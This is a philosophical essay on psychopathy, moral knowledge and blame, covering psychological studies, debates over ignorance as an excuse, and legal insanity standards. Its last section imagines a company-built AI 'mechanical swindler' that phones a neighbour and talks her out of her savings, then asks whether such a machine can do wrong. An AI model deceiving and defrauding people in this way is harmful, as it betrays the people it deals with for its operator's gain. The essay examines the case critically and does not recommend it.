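A more specific deficit might also explain why the results are so mixed. Cardinale and Marsh (2015), in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, point out that most studies ask about physical harm, although psychopaths seem to miss other people's distress. Anyone can learn that hitting people is forbidden, but someone to whom fear means little may find it harder to learn what is wrong with a threat.

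In their first study, 40 people from Georgetown University and the surrounding area rated how acceptable it would be to make various remarks to someone, from 1 (never) to 4 (always). Some of the remarks were threats, such as "You better watch your back". The threats had an average rating of 1.62, so people mostly thought them rarely or never acceptable. But participants with more psychopathic traits were more tolerant of them (a correlation of 0.35, or about 12% of the variation). Participants' answers to a questionnaire about the moral importance of harm had no clear relationship to psychopathic traits (a correlation of −0.13).

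The two questionnaires also differ in that one asks about particular remarks and the other about general principles. Cardinale and Marsh therefore wrote eight stories, each in four versions, in which the victim was frightened, physically harmed, both or neither. They gave these to 39 people in a second study and used them again in a third. Across the three studies, more psychopathic people judged causing fear more leniently, but judged physical harm much as others did. In the third, people's judgements about causing fear also predicted how much they used aggression to get what they wanted.

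These were small samples of ordinary people. In the first study, participants with more psychopathic traits were also less likely to think that the threats would frighten them, and this partly accounted for their tolerance. Cardinale and Marsh also quote a psychopathic sex offender who said in a prison interview that he knew his victims were frightened but didn't really understand it, because he had been frightened himself and hadn't found it unpleasant. If he was telling the truth, he was wrong about what fear is like for most people. This is a factual mistake, like the mistaken swindler's, and a person who understands the concept of wrongness can still make it.

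### His own view or other people's?

We can't tell from most of these experiments whether a psychopath is giving his own opinion or repeating what he has heard. Gawronski and Ng discuss a study in which some participants gave their own verdicts on moral dilemmas and others gave the verdicts they thought society would give. If psychopaths knew society's standards but didn't care about them, only their own verdicts should be unusual. If they didn't know the standards, they should also be wrong about society's verdicts. Not knowing and not caring both seem to play a role. But the participants were recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and, like the students, they were members of the public with more or fewer psychopathic traits.

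*Are Psychopaths Responsible?* summarises experiments in which Sinnott-Armstrong and his collaborators tried to get round the problem of sincerity by measuring reactions that people can't easily fake. They gave prisoners a priming task, in which a word such as "murder" appears just before something else that the prisoner has to respond to. A negative reaction to the word affects his response in less than a second, before he can control it. Prisoners low in psychopathy showed this effect for words naming moral wrongs. The effect was much weaker or absent in those high in psychopathy, although they reacted normally to unpleasant words that had nothing to do with morality.

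He concludes that psychopaths can state moral rules but don't appreciate them, and that they use moral language in inverted commas. This is more pessimistic than the conclusion he and his co-authors drew from the sorting task in 2012. His summary doesn't give the number of prisoners or the size of the difference, so the strength of the evidence is hard to judge.

Even a large difference might not show what Sinnott-Armstrong thinks it does. He compares his method with research on implicit bias, which suggests that people who reject racism may still have automatic racist reactions. Despite those reactions, we usually say that such people really believe in equality, and not only in inverted commas. If a sincere belief can exist alongside the wrong automatic reaction, it can presumably exist without the right one. Many people think tax evasion is wrong but feel nothing when they read the words.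 Sinnott-Armstrong can answer that psychopaths are practised liars, so we have less reason to trust what they say. That is true, but it should make us unsure what they believe rather than convince us that they have no moral beliefs.

Ayob and Thornton suggest looking at apologies instead. A sincere apology requires remorse, or at least the capacity for it, which psychopaths lack. Ayob and Thornton infer that psychopaths' moral understanding is seriously impaired. Expressivists, who connect moral judgement closely with feeling, can readily accept this inference. Others may think that the swindler could fully understand that he owes his neighbour an apology and still be unable to give her a sincere one. Lack of remorse is also one of the features clinicians use to recognise psychopaths, so it is hardly a new discovery about them. Whether someone can judge an act wrong without being able to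 regret it is close to the question that Brink and the internalists were arguing about.

Milevski cites a study of emotional language in general, in which psychopaths rated "a man running from a monster" and "a man surfing on a large wave" as similarly positive. He thinks this and Blair's results suggest that psychopaths aren't competent with moral words, though he admits that researchers still disagree. But someone could misjudge the emotional tone of such phrases and still know what "wrong" means.

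Brain scans haven't resolved the disagreement. Lenzen, Donges and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the neural correlates of (altered) moral cognition in psychopaths*, pooled 45 analyses of brain activity during tasks involving morality, empathy or understanding other minds. They found that psychopathy was associated with less activity in some regions, including the amygdala, which is important for emotion, and more in others. They call their results preliminary and say the differences could be a cause or a consequence of the disorder. Unusual scans also don't show whether psychopaths understand moral rules, since they might well occur both in people who know the rules but feel nothing and in people who don't understand them.

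### Who counts as a psychopath?

In 2017 Jarkko Jalava and Stephanie Griffiths criticised philosophers for reading too much into research on psychopaths. Much of this criticism is fair. Philosophers have based arguments about the nature of moral judgement on Blair's study of ten psychopaths, and some have reported his main result backwards. It is also easy to take a finding that people with more psychopathic traits were slightly more tolerant of threats as showing that psychopaths can't tell right from wrong, even though the people studied may have been students who had never been in trouble.

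The checklist's usual threshold for a diagnosis is 30 points, but Hauser and colleagues report that the German manual treats 25 as a high degree of psychopathy. So a man who scores 27 could count as highly psychopathic in a German study without meeting the usual threshold for a diagnosis.

People with the same score can also be very different. Only four of the 20 items concern the affective traits that interest philosophers most: lack of remorse, shallow emotions, lack of empathy and failure to accept responsibility. The other 16 can add up to 32 points, so a man could in principle qualify as a psychopath without showing any of those four traits. This would be very unusual, but it shows that the total score is a poor guide to whether someone lacks empathy. A cold and charming swindler who has never been impulsive or in trouble with the police could get full marks for all the affective and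 interpersonal items and still have only 16 points.

Psychiatrists also have doubts about psychopathy as a diagnosis. *Neuroscientific and Genetic Evidence in Criminal Cases* notes that after a long controversy, the American Psychiatric Association did not include psychopathy as a separate personality disorder in the fifth edition of its diagnostic manual. Lenzen and colleagues say that most psychopaths meet the criteria for the manual's nearest category, antisocial personality disorder, but that few people with that disorder are psychopaths. Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen goes further in *Psychopathy Unmasked* (2025) and argues that decades of research have failed to support the diagnosis.

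If Larsen is right, we shouldn't expect a single answer about what psychopaths know. Some people with high scores may be like the indifferent swindler and others like the uncomprehending one, and an average of the two would describe neither. Brink needs only one real amoralist to refute the strongest form of judgement internalism, but the experiments compare group averages, which can't show that any particular prisoner is an amoralist.

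Many people with high psychopathy scores can say which acts others regard as morally wrong, and can often tell these acts from breaches of convention, so it is false that psychopaths in general have no grasp of moral rules. Some of them seem to give less weight to other people's fear, or to react less to the idea of murder. It is still an open question whether they hold moral views of their own and ignore them, or only know about other people's.

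### Knowing that it is wrong, and its being wrong

If the swindler knows that taking the money is wrong, then it is wrong, even though he doesn't care, because nobody can know something that isn't true. Anyone who thinks the act isn't wrong for him has to say that he knows only what other people call wrong. Cima and colleagues found that psychopaths give much the same answers as other people, but this doesn't show that the act is wrong, because both groups could give the same answers even if those answers were false.

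Now suppose a psychopath who swindles his neighbour doesn't know that it's wrong. A driver who can't tell red from green may go through a red light without realising it, but the light is still red. If there are facts about what is wrong, the psychopath can miss them in the same way, because he lacks some ability. His ignorance may affect whether we should blame him, but it gives us no reason to think that his neighbour wasn't wronged.

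The psychopathy objection doesn't depend on the psychopath being ignorant. It is about a man whom no sound deliberation could move, and he might know everything his neighbour knows. A man who doesn't yet understand why robbing someone matters might be moved if he came to understand it. Testing what psychopaths know therefore can't show which of them are beyond persuasion, or whether being beyond persuasion affects what is wrong.

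The findings could still affect the debate about realism indirectly. One of the best-known arguments for expressivism starts from judgement internalism, the view that moral judgements motivate us by themselves. Beliefs about facts don't, the argument goes, so moral judgements can't just be beliefs about facts. A clear case of a psychopath who sincerely judged that swindling was wrong, but had no motivation to avoid it, would refute internalism as it stands. Expressivists would then have to weaken it, perhaps by limiting it to psychologically normal people, or find another argument. Either way, they could still condemn what he did to his neighbour.

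## Is someone to blame for a wrong they could not see?

Condemning what the swindler did to his neighbour is different from blaming him for it. Suppose his lawyer tells the court that he isn't to blame for taking the money because he has never been able to see why other people's losses matter. She is making an excuse for him, and he needs one only if he did something wrong. If the money had been a present, she would instead say that he did nothing wrong.

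The two defences also have different consequences. If the money was a present, he can keep it and the bank should not stop the transfer, but if he only has an excuse, he must give the money back and the bank should stop him if it can. Clancy (2017), in *What Counts as Desiring the Actual Good?*, separates wrongness from blame so completely that someone could deserve praise for acting wrongly.

Much of the psychopathy objection's appeal probably comes from confusing these defences. When we learn that nothing could have made the man care, it seems unfair to resent him, so we start to think he did nothing wrong. Anyone inclined to think so can ask herself whether he may keep the money. If she thinks he has to return it, she was doubting whether he is to blame rather than whether he acted wrongly.

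This diagnosis doesn't answer Williams or Gilbert Harman. The objection links wrongness to reasons and reasons to motivation, and none of its steps involves blame. Williams was willing to call the cruel husband cruel, and Harman thought "wrong" too mild a word for Hitler, so neither was arguing for leniency. To reject the objection, someone who finds both premises convincing still has to find a fault in one of them.

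Someone can also be blameless without having done wrong, and so without needing an excuse. We don't blame a baby for pulling the neighbour's hair, because moral demands don't apply to him yet. Gilbert Harman could say, for a similar reason, that they don't apply to a man whom nothing could move. So a realist who thinks the swindler did wrong but isn't to blame has to explain why he is more like Anne, who poisoned her husband by mistake, than like the baby. One difference from the baby is that the swindler knows whose money he is taking and what the loss will do to her.

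### JoJo

*Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility* (Wolf, 1987) gives a well-known case for excusing people who can't see that they are doing wrong. JoJo is the favourite son of a sadistic dictator, who lets the boy follow him around as he works. JoJo grows up to share his father's values, and as an adult he has people imprisoned, tortured or killed on a whim, though nobody forces him to. When he asks himself whether he really wants to be this sort of person, he answers yes.

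Wolf criticizes the theory that people are responsible for whatever expresses their real selves. Faraci and Shoemaker (2010), in *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility*, explain the theory's appeal with the example of a kleptomaniac, who steals because of a desire that isn't really her own. JoJo fully endorses his desires, so the theory implies that he is responsible for the torture. Wolf thinks he isn't, because it is unclear whether anyone with his childhood could have turned out differently. She adds the condition that the real self must be sane, meaning able to tell right from wrong. She also thinks that many slaveholders, Nazis and male chauvinists were not fully responsible, because they grew up in societies that taught them mistaken values.

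We all have values we couldn't help acquiring, and Wolf doesn't think this excuses everybody. She thinks JoJo has an excuse because his values are mistaken and he can't see that they are. Her argument therefore requires that torture be wrong even when JoJo does it. If torture were permissible for anyone who approved of it, there would be no mistake for JoJo to see. Faraci and Shoemaker complain that Wolf's account is too realist, since it seems to require moral facts that sane people recognise much as they recognise physical objects. An expressivist could perhaps avoid this objection by treating "his values are mistaken" as a rejection of those values. But an agent relativist who judges JoJo by JoJo's own values can't use Wolf's excuse.

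Faraci and Shoemaker also doubt that most people share Wolf's intuition. They gave three groups of 30 students at Bowling Green State University each a different version of the story and asked how blameworthy JoJo was, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely).

| What the students read about JoJo | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Nothing about his upbringing | 5.8 |
| His father raised him in a country cut off from the outside world | 4.77 |
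| The same, but at 21 he spent a year in a country whose leaders respect their people | 4.93 |

Hearing about JoJo's childhood lowered the students' blame rating by about a point, but nobody who read Wolf's version thought he was entirely blameless. His year abroad made no significant difference to the rating. Faraci and Shoemaker suggest that the students doubted whether a year could overcome such deep ignorance, and that they blamed him less because it would be hard for him to learn better. The researchers admit that their groups may have been too small to reveal a difference.

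The students may also have assumed that JoJo could learn that torture is wrong if he tried. When Faraci and Shoemaker taught the example, their classes found it very hard to believe that he couldn't recognise this. Faraci and Shoemaker argue that Wolf shows only that JoJo doesn't know torture is wrong, not that he can't know it. This is a reasonable criticism of her example, but it doesn't settle what we should say about someone who really can't know.

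### Tracing blame back to a knowing fault

Gideon Rosen argues that ignorance can excuse a wrongdoer even if they could have seen that the act was wrong. Michael Zimmerman made a similar argument in 1997. Elizabeth Harman's *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?* (2011) sets out Rosen's argument before criticising it. Rosen's argument goes roughly as follows.

1. Someone who does wrong in ignorance is to blame for it only if he is to blame for being ignorant.
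2. We don't choose our beliefs directly, so he is to blame for being ignorant only if he is to blame for some earlier lapse, such as not asking a question or not stopping to think.
3. Either he knew at the time that he was doing the wrong thing, or that lapse happened in ignorance too. If it did, we have to go back to step 1 and look for a lapse that was earlier still.
4. So he is to blame only if, somewhere in this history, he knowingly acted as he shouldn't have.

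Rosen describes a surgeon who orders type A blood for a patient with type B because she forgot to double-check the chart. She didn't know the blood was wrong, and she wasn't thinking about the chart when she forgot to check it. She might be to blame if she knew she often forgot charts and had decided not to ask anyone to remind her. But Rosen thinks she is blameless if she had no warning that she would forget.

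Rosen says the same of an ancient slaveholder. The man's slaves are prisoners of war, and he doesn't think them inferior, only unlucky. He thinks about morality as much as other people do, and nobody has ever suggested to him that slavery is wrong. Rosen accepts that it is wrong for the man to keep slaves but thinks he isn't to blame.

This argument gives psychopaths no special exemption. It would excuse the clannish swindler if he had never knowingly neglected to examine his clan's beliefs, and it might even excuse the indifferent swindler, who says that the swindle is wrong. Rosen holds that someone does wrong knowingly only if he believes he has most reason to do something else. A man who thinks "it's wrong, but so what?" doesn't believe that, so Rosen counts him as acting in ignorance. Rosen also thinks we can seldom tell whether anyone has acted against his own better judgement, and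 so seldom know that anyone is to blame for anything.

Critics have attacked several of the steps. Alexander Guerrero challenged the first, and Elizabeth Harman illustrates his point with Alice, who spoons a white powder into Bob's coffee. Alice thinks it equally likely to be sugar or cyanide, and it is cyanide. She didn't know she was poisoning him, but we can blame her without looking into her past. So merely being unsure doesn't excuse someone, even if a false belief may. The clannish swindler is in Alice's position if his cousin has made him doubt whether cheating outsiders is all right.

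William FitzPatrick argues that people can be blamed for a wrong they didn't see even if their ignorance doesn't trace back to something they knew was wrong. He considers Mr. Potter, the ruthless businessman in the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, who sincerely thinks that his methods are only aggressive. Potter may have reached this opinion through arrogance, laziness or contempt for other people's views that he didn't notice in himself. FitzPatrick thinks we could reasonably have expected him to do better, and that this is enough to blame him. Michele Moody-Adams adds that people who profit from a practice often fail to see that it is wrong because they don't want to see it. The clannish swindler has an obvious motive for believing what his clan taught him about outsiders' money.

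Elizabeth Harman goes further, claiming that the slaveholder would be to blame even if he had formed his opinions with perfect care. She thinks Rosen draws the wrong lesson from cases of factual ignorance. Anne is blameless because she isn't aware of poisoning anyone, or even of taking a risk. The slaveholder knows that he is enslaving people, and Harman thinks this knowledge is enough to make him blameworthy, whatever he believes about the morality of slavery. She would presumably say the same of the clannish swindler.

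Harman thinks we have a moral duty to believe the moral truths that bear on what we do. One explanation, which she adapts from Nomy Arpaly, is that people are to blame for caring too little about what matters. Believing that it is fine to rob outsiders is itself a way of caring too little about them. If someone came to this belief honestly and reasonably, Harman says he was unlucky, because his circumstances made him a morally worse person.

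Harman presents this as an alternative to Rosen's picture rather than a proof that he is wrong. Its main support is that it lets us blame the people we ordinarily blame. In *Ethics is Hard! What Follows?*, Harman (2019) accepts that thoughtful people who are trying to live morally make mistakes, but in *Moral Testimony Goes Only So Far* (2019) she still denies that a false moral view can make anyone blameless. Abbate (2020), in *On Moral Ignorance and Mistakes of Fact*, discusses a puzzle that this creates. Harman thinks that people sometimes have an excuse when they fail to realise an ordinary fact for which they have enough evidence, so why should moral ignorance never be an excuse? Harman could answer that someone can miss a fact without caring too little about anyone.

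Psychopaths reveal a tension in Harman's position. One objection to it is that we can't blame people for what never occurred to them. Harman replies with the example of someone who smells a gas leak during a blackout and lights a match to find the way out. We can blame that person for not realising the danger. But that person was able to realise it, whereas the uncomprehending swindler may be unable to realise what is wrong with robbing his neighbour. The swindler has an excuse if blame requires that ability, but if it requires only that he cares too little about his neighbour, he is as blameworthy as anyone could be. Clancy accepts that blame requires only this lack of care, and concludes that psychopaths are to blame for what they do.

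### What does a psychopath intend?

Neil Levy agrees that blame depends on the attitudes behind an act, but he thinks this reduces the blame psychopaths deserve. He holds that how much we should blame someone depends on what they intended and which facts they saw as possibly relevant. Levy argues that many psychopaths don't grasp what harming a person is. They can intend to hurt somebody who happens to be a person, but their intention is more like ours when we hurt an animal.

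Levy's argument relies on the idea that a person thinks of herself as someone who lasts through time and has plans for her life. On this view, hurting a person is usually worse than hurting an animal because it interferes with those plans. Levy thinks that to understand this harm, you need some idea of what it is like to have such plans, which requires what psychologists call mental time travel, the ability to relive your past and imagine yourself in the future.

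Some psychopaths seem bad at this. One prisoner told interviewers that he was going to be a chef, a surgeon, a pilot and an architect, though he wasn't qualified for any of them. Another, who had conned and robbed vulnerable elderly women, said they "got their money's worth" from his attentions. A third felt no worse about his victims than about squashing a bug. Levy takes remarks like these to show that the speakers don't just fail to share other people's feelings, but also fail to see that other people have lives of their own.

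Talk about squashing bugs can also express contempt, so it is hard to know how much to infer from it. Even if Levy is right about these men, his argument doesn't cover the swindler who spent six months winning his neighbour's trust. Levy himself says that psychopaths who carry out long plans may not have this deficit, and the swindler probably had to find out what she was saving for. Levy's argument works best for impulsive offenders, who aren't clear examples of the people the psychopathy objection is about.

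Levy also gives the example of a psychopath in a slave-owning society who breaks its rules by not helping to hunt an escaped slave. Levy thinks we should excuse him because the rules mean nothing to him. Good rules mean just as little to him, so Levy concludes that we should excuse him when he breaks those too. But the psychopath doesn't need an excuse for staying out of the hunt, because he did nothing wrong. That is enough to explain why we don't blame him, so we can't infer from this case whether to blame him when he robs someone.

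### Disrespect and lack of respect

Matthew Talbert (2021), in *Psychopaths and Symmetry*, thinks that a psychopath shows enough contempt for other people to deserve blame. A psychopathic swindler, for example, can weigh considerations and act on the result. If he takes his neighbour's money knowing that she will lose her home, he is in effect judging that her loss is no reason to stop. Talbert thinks she can properly resent this judgement, even if the swindler could never put it in moral terms.

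Dana Nelkin objected in 2015 that failing to respect someone is different from disrespecting her. She uses Gary Watson's example of Psychlops, a simple creature that can judge only what tastes good and how to get it. If Psychlops eats you, it acts as if your death didn't matter, but this makes it ferocious rather than malicious. Nelkin thinks that a psychopath can't show any more ill will than Psychlops can, because he too can't see other people's interests as reasons.

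Psychlops is a poor model for the swindler. As Watson says, psychopaths live among us as colleagues and relatives, and they can oppose what someone wants just because she wants it. But in another argument, Nelkin imagines a psychopath who likes beer, cigarettes, car chases and seeing other people enjoy themselves. He may even like causing their enjoyment, but he never does anything for their sake. Nelkin says he isn't kind. If kindness requires more than enjoying other people's pleasure, she argues, cruelty must require more than enjoying their pain. To be cruel, the psychopath would also have to judge, for example, that his victim's moral standing isn't a good enough reason to stop, and he can't make such judgements.

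Talbert replies that the example seems convincing partly because the man is seedy. We could instead imagine someone who loves giving people opera, poetry and good wine, and whose efforts make their lives go better. He still wouldn't be acting for their sake, but something like gratitude would be appropriate, even if "kind" isn't quite the right word for him. Talbert thinks the same is true of resentment. Perhaps, strictly speaking, we can resent only people who are capable of understanding morality, but a very similar emotion would be a fitting response to someone who can reason well and has deliberately set himself against us without justification.

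This reply makes the dispute partly about words, but the choice of emotion can still matter. Watson thinks resentment involves making a demand of someone, and there is little point in demanding an apology from a man who can't understand why he owes one. The neighbour could feel Talbert's substitute emotion without expecting any answer.

Talbert's most effective argument is about ordinary wrongdoers. Suppose two people injure you to get what they want, and neither thinks about whether it is justified. One of them could have seen that it wasn't, but the other is a psychopath and couldn't. Nelkin says that people who can understand morality are capable of a worse kind of indifference, because they can know what they are rejecting. But the first person didn't know, because she never considered the question. If blame requires a knowing rejection of morality, we can't blame her either, and Nelkin's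 view becomes almost as sweeping as Rosen's. If it doesn't, Nelkin needs another reason to excuse the psychopath. She could say, like FitzPatrick, that it is fair to expect better only of someone who is capable of better. That is plausible, but an argument about fairness doesn't show that the psychopath isn't cruel.

### Unmoved or unaware?

Someone can combine these views by distinguishing two kinds of responsibility. An act is attributable to a person if it expresses his character. He is accountable for it if others can appropriately hold him to a moral demand and resent or punish him for breaking it. Watson thinks psychopaths are cruel but not accountable for their cruelty, while Talbert thinks anyone who is cruel is accountable for it.

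David Shoemaker also separates the two. In 2011 he argued that psychopaths aren't accountable because they lack empathy. He says they can identify what other people feel but don't feel it with them, which makes them insensitive to some moral reasons. He thinks they may still be criminally responsible, because they can see other reasons to obey the law, such as staying out of prison.

Finlay (2011), in *The Selves and the Shoemaker*, objects that calling psychopaths "insensitive" to moral reasons could mean that they are unaware of those reasons or only that they are unmoved by them. Being unaware of a reason is a plausible excuse. But if a man understands that his neighbour is frightened and merely doesn't share her fear, it is hard to see why he would be unaware of the reason her fear gives him. Not sharing her fear would explain why he is unmoved, but Finlay thinks that excusing people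 for being unmoved would make it too easy to escape blame.

Shoemaker replies that psychopaths may know other people's emotions only as a person blind from birth knows that grass is green. Finlay answers that anyone who knows emotions only in this way already fails to understand them, and he thinks the evidence favours the view that psychopaths do fail. If so, they may have an excuse when they miss something about their victims' feelings. The swindler seems to have missed very little, since he knew what would worry his neighbour's daughter and the bank, and carefully hid it from them.

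Finlay also sketches a view opposite to Shoemaker's, that psychopaths are morally but not criminally responsible. We can judge a man's character harshly for what he knowingly does, even if he couldn't have been different, but it seems unjust to punish him for what he never had the power to avoid. Psychopaths tend to be reckless about their own futures as well as other people's, so the threat of prison may not restrain them. But as Finlay admits, a man who can't avoid crime altogether may be able to avoid any particular crime, and somebody who works on a fraud for six months has plenty of chances to stop.

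### Knowing and appreciating

Courts have to decide how to treat defendants who could not see that their acts were wrong. Under the M'Naghten Rules, which English judges laid down in 1843, a defendant counts as sane if he knew what he was doing and knew that it was wrong. Psychopaths usually pass this test, because they know what the law forbids. But many jurisdictions now ask whether a mental disorder left the defendant unable to appreciate that his act was wrong. That question makes sense only if the act was wrong, since an innocent act has no wrongness to appreciate.

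Appreciating that an act is wrong is supposed to involve more than knowing that other people forbid it. Sinnott-Armstrong complains that statutes and court decisions don't explain what else it involves. He suggests an automatic negative reaction to words like "murder", which was weak or absent in the psychopathic prisoners he tested. He concludes that psychopaths lack this appreciation and are not accountable, although their acts express their characters.

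Sinnott-Armstrong therefore proposes that courts find psychopaths not guilty by reason of insanity, or reach a similar verdict, and confine them in secure institutions that aim to manage and treat them. He thinks releasing them would be disastrous because they would probably offend again. He cites intensive behavioural programmes that don't cure psychopaths but show some promise in reducing the harm they do. Separating psychopaths from other prisoners would also protect those prisoners and the guards, and courts might be able to give shorter sentences to less dangerous offenders.

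The evidence may be too weak to support such a large change. Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen points out that the differences in moral judgement found in the 2018 meta-analysis were "by no means robust". Sinnott-Armstrong also limits his conclusion to central prohibitions, such as those on murder and serious assault, so it may not cover a man who talks someone out of her savings. People with the same psychopathy score can differ greatly, so a court would need to know what this particular man appreciates.

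When the evidence is this uncertain, whether a defendant is punished can depend heavily on who has the burden of proof. Shaw argues in *Legal Responsibility* that a reasonable doubt about psychopaths' capacity for moral understanding should be enough to exempt them from punishment. If the defendant had to prove that he was insane, he might go to prison despite the same doubt.

Ken Levy (2011), in *Dangerous Psychopaths*, rejects the insanity verdict for psychopaths. (He is not the Neil Levy who wrote about what psychopaths intend.) He thinks psychopaths are criminally responsible even though they aren't morally responsible, so the state may punish them. He also argues that the law should recognise psychopathy as a mental illness, so that the state could also detain dangerous psychopaths to protect other people.

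The seriousness of a crime limits how long a court can fairly imprison someone for it. Confinement for the sake of safety has no such limit, which is a problem because a person can stay dangerous for much longer, especially if treatment doesn't work. Suppose the swindler had an accomplice who felt sorry for the neighbour but helped to rob her anyway. The accomplice might serve three years in prison, while the swindler, whom the court excused, might spend the rest of his life in a secure hospital.

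## What follows for an artificial agent whose values were designed?

A company built the mechanical swindler to raise money, and the machine telephoned the neighbour and talked her out of her savings. A court could not do much with the machine, because it would be odd to send it to prison and odder still to send it to a hospital. But we first have to ask whether the machine did anything wrong, or only caused a harm for which the company is responsible.

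If a loose roof tile injures someone, the builder may have done wrong, but the tile hasn't. Perhaps the machine is more like the tile than like a man. In that case the machine did no wrong, but its approval of the swindle isn't the reason. A machine with the opposite values would be just as incapable of doing wrong. Whether or not the machine can do wrong, the neighbour can claim her money back from the company.

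### Is the machine a psychopath?

Journalists like to call AI systems psychopaths. Nerantzi (2025), in *“All AIs are Psychopaths”?*, finds two real similarities. Neither psychopaths nor AI systems feel remorse or compassion, yet both can find effective ways to reach their goals. Both can also imitate feelings they don't have. Jack Henry Abbott, a prisoner diagnosed with psychopathy, wrote that he knew a whole range of emotions only through words, reading and his imagination. A customer-service chatbot can likewise detect signs of anger in a customer's message and produce a sympathetic answer without feeling sympathy.

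The comparison doesn't fit every psychopath. The man who robbed a petrol station because he had left his wallet at home is nothing like a well-designed machine. Nerantzi compares people who lack empathy and manipulate others, but who plan carefully and may do well in business, with AI systems that choose whatever actions best serve a goal someone has given them.

A psychopath still differs greatly from an AI system. He is conscious and can suffer, and Nerantzi sees too little evidence that either is true of any AI system. He could in principle feel remorse and lacks it because something has gone wrong with him, whereas the machine lacks it because, as far as anyone knows, it feels nothing. He can also give up a goal he no longer likes, but engineers call a machine autonomous even if it can choose only the means to its goal.

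Nerantzi also makes psychopaths sound more like machines than they probably are. She writes that they treat every moral rule as a convention, but Blair's ten patients tended to treat conventions as moral rules.

Comparing AI systems with psychopaths is most useful as a test of consistency. Most writers on the subject deny that AI systems can be morally or criminally responsible, partly because these systems lack moral emotions. Nerantzi points out that this reason would also excuse psychopaths, whom courts usually convict. Anyone who thinks the courts are right can't exempt a machine just because it has no moral emotions. Machines may still lack other things that responsibility requires, such as the capacity to suffer, so this argument doesn't show that we should put them on trial. A penalty that can't cause suffering is hardly a punishment, although a machine built to raise money might respond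 to the threat of a fine.

### Does doing wrong require feeling?

Some legal systems convict corporations, which have no feelings of their own. But a corporation contains people who do, as Semler (2025) points out in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*. It is harder to say whether something with no experience anywhere in it could be a moral agent, by which Semler means something that can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does. She imagines helping engineers who have no way of making a robot conscious to build one that is a moral agent, and she thinks they could succeed in principle.

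According to Semler, a moral agent must be able to act, which takes beliefs, desires and intentions, but these often don't feel like anything. For example, Kaitlyn takes her passport to Zurich because she believes that Switzerland is a country, and this belief doesn't feel like anything. Thea wants a marker so that she can write on a whiteboard, and her desire needn't come with any feeling either. A moral agent must also have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand why acts are wrong. Semler thinks this understanding involves abilities such as following someone's explanation, putting it in one's own words and applying it to a similar case. None of these seems to require experience.

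Carissa Véliz, who calls algorithms "moral zombies", disagrees. She thinks a moral agent must have some sense of what pain and pleasure are, though it need not have felt every kind of pain. Semler answers that we often understand wrongs we have never experienced. Someone who has never been a refugee can see why it matters that another person is one, and we don't need to know what an octopus feels to see why hurting one is wrong.

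These examples don't fully answer Véliz's point, because everyone in them has felt some pain and can reason from it. Semler admits this and accepts that her claim is partly speculative, since we know of nothing that understands morality without being conscious. But she asks what such a being would be missing. Suppose a creature is just like a human but has no experiences, and it injures someone. It knows that this was wrong, can explain why, and offers compensation. It doesn't know how an injury feels, but Semler can't see why that should excuse it. I think she is right if the creature really understands its own explanation, but Véliz doubts that it could.

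Some philosophers argue that psychopaths show what happens to moral agency without empathy. Semler replies that psychopaths may just be bad moral agents. She also denies that a machine without feelings would have to be selfish. It could want people to do well, and it might even have more desires about them than about itself, since getting what it wanted for itself would bring it no pleasure. The mechanical swindler robs people because its makers gave it the wrong goal, and if Semler is right, they could have given it a better one without giving it feelings.

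Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, focuses more on whose ethics a machine is following than on feeling. Lu distinguishes the principles that designers impose on a machine from the "AI's own ethics". A machine would have its own ethics if it could work out moral principles for itself, intend to act on them, and revise them when it found inconsistencies. Lu compares Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, with AlphaGo and its successors, which play the board game Go. Deep Blue relied on fast searching and on its designers' ways of evaluating positions. The Go programs, some of which learned by playing against themselves, found moves that professional players went on to study. Lu thinks today's AI systems are still at the Deep Blue stage in ethics.

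It can't matter very much that someone else supplied the machine's values, since the clannish swindler's relatives supplied his and the dictator supplied JoJo's. It matters more whether the agent can question its values. If a machine can only look for better ways of raising money, it is a tool, and the company did the swindling. The difficult case is a machine that can ask whether money is worth raising by swindling the neighbour and concludes that it is. Lu leaves open whether such a machine would be responsible for what it does, but we can suppose for the sake of argument that it can act wrongly.

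### Can a company build permission into a machine?

Suppose the company's engineers also make the machine approve of taking money from anyone it can persuade to pay. According to simple subjectivism, the swindle is then not wrong for the machine. The company could make any fraud permissible for whoever carries it out by giving the job to a machine that approves of it. This is like the case of the swindler who clears himself through hypnosis, except that someone else chooses the agent's attitudes. A subjectivist can add that it was wrong of the directors to have the machine built, but only if the directors disapprove of doing so.

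Most of the other views treat the machine much as they treat the psychopath. For Gilbert Harman, it would resemble the extraterrestrials who care nothing for human life. We could say that what it did was wrong, and that it was wrong of the directors if they have any concern for people like the neighbour, but we couldn't say that it was wrong of the machine. On Railton's view, or Foot's in 1972, the swindle was wrong but the machine had no reason to hold back. For Parfit and Scanlon, the neighbour's need was a reason to hold back, and the engineers built a machine that can't respond to it. On an appraiser relativist or expressivist view, the neighbour can condemn the machine as firmly as she would condemn a man. Error theorists have to say that nothing here was wrong, including building the machine.

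Two views are harder to apply to a machine. Foot later based reasons on what human beings need to live well, which doesn't tell us whether a machine reasons badly when it ignores justice. Korsgaard thinks that anyone who takes anything to be a reason must value humanity. But the company seems to have built a "shmagent", the imaginary planner that Enoch used against views like hers. She could reply that the machine doesn't act for reasons, or that its values are inconsistent. The engineers can't refute her by pointing to the machine, because we would still have to decide whether its behavior counts as acting for reasons.

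On all these views, whether somebody chose the machine's values on purpose doesn't affect whether its act is wrong, though it may affect who is to blame. JoJo's father more or less designed his son's values, and we may blame him for the torture that JoJo orders. But bringing up a son who approves of torture didn't make it permissible.

### What if we are the ones who can't see it?

Anyone who says that the machine acts wrongly, whatever values its makers gave it, has to consider the uncomfortable possibility that we could be in the machine's position. In one thought experiment, there is a proof that we ought to make helium above all else. We follow the proof and know everything about helium, but none of us can see any appeal in it. Aliens who do care about helium are appalled that we waste our time on games and love affairs, and they see us as psychopaths.

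The "ought" in this story covers everything that bears on what to do, not only morality. Whether the story is possible depends on the relation between what we ought to do and what we would want if we understood everything. The table applies three views of that relation to a machine that now wants only to raise money.

| View | What ought the machine to do? | Would it want to do this if it understood everything? |
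|---|---|---|
| What an agent ought to do is independent of what it wants, and understanding may leave it cold | Leave the savings alone | Perhaps not |
| What an agent ought to do is independent of what it wants, but full understanding always moves it | Leave the savings alone | Yes |
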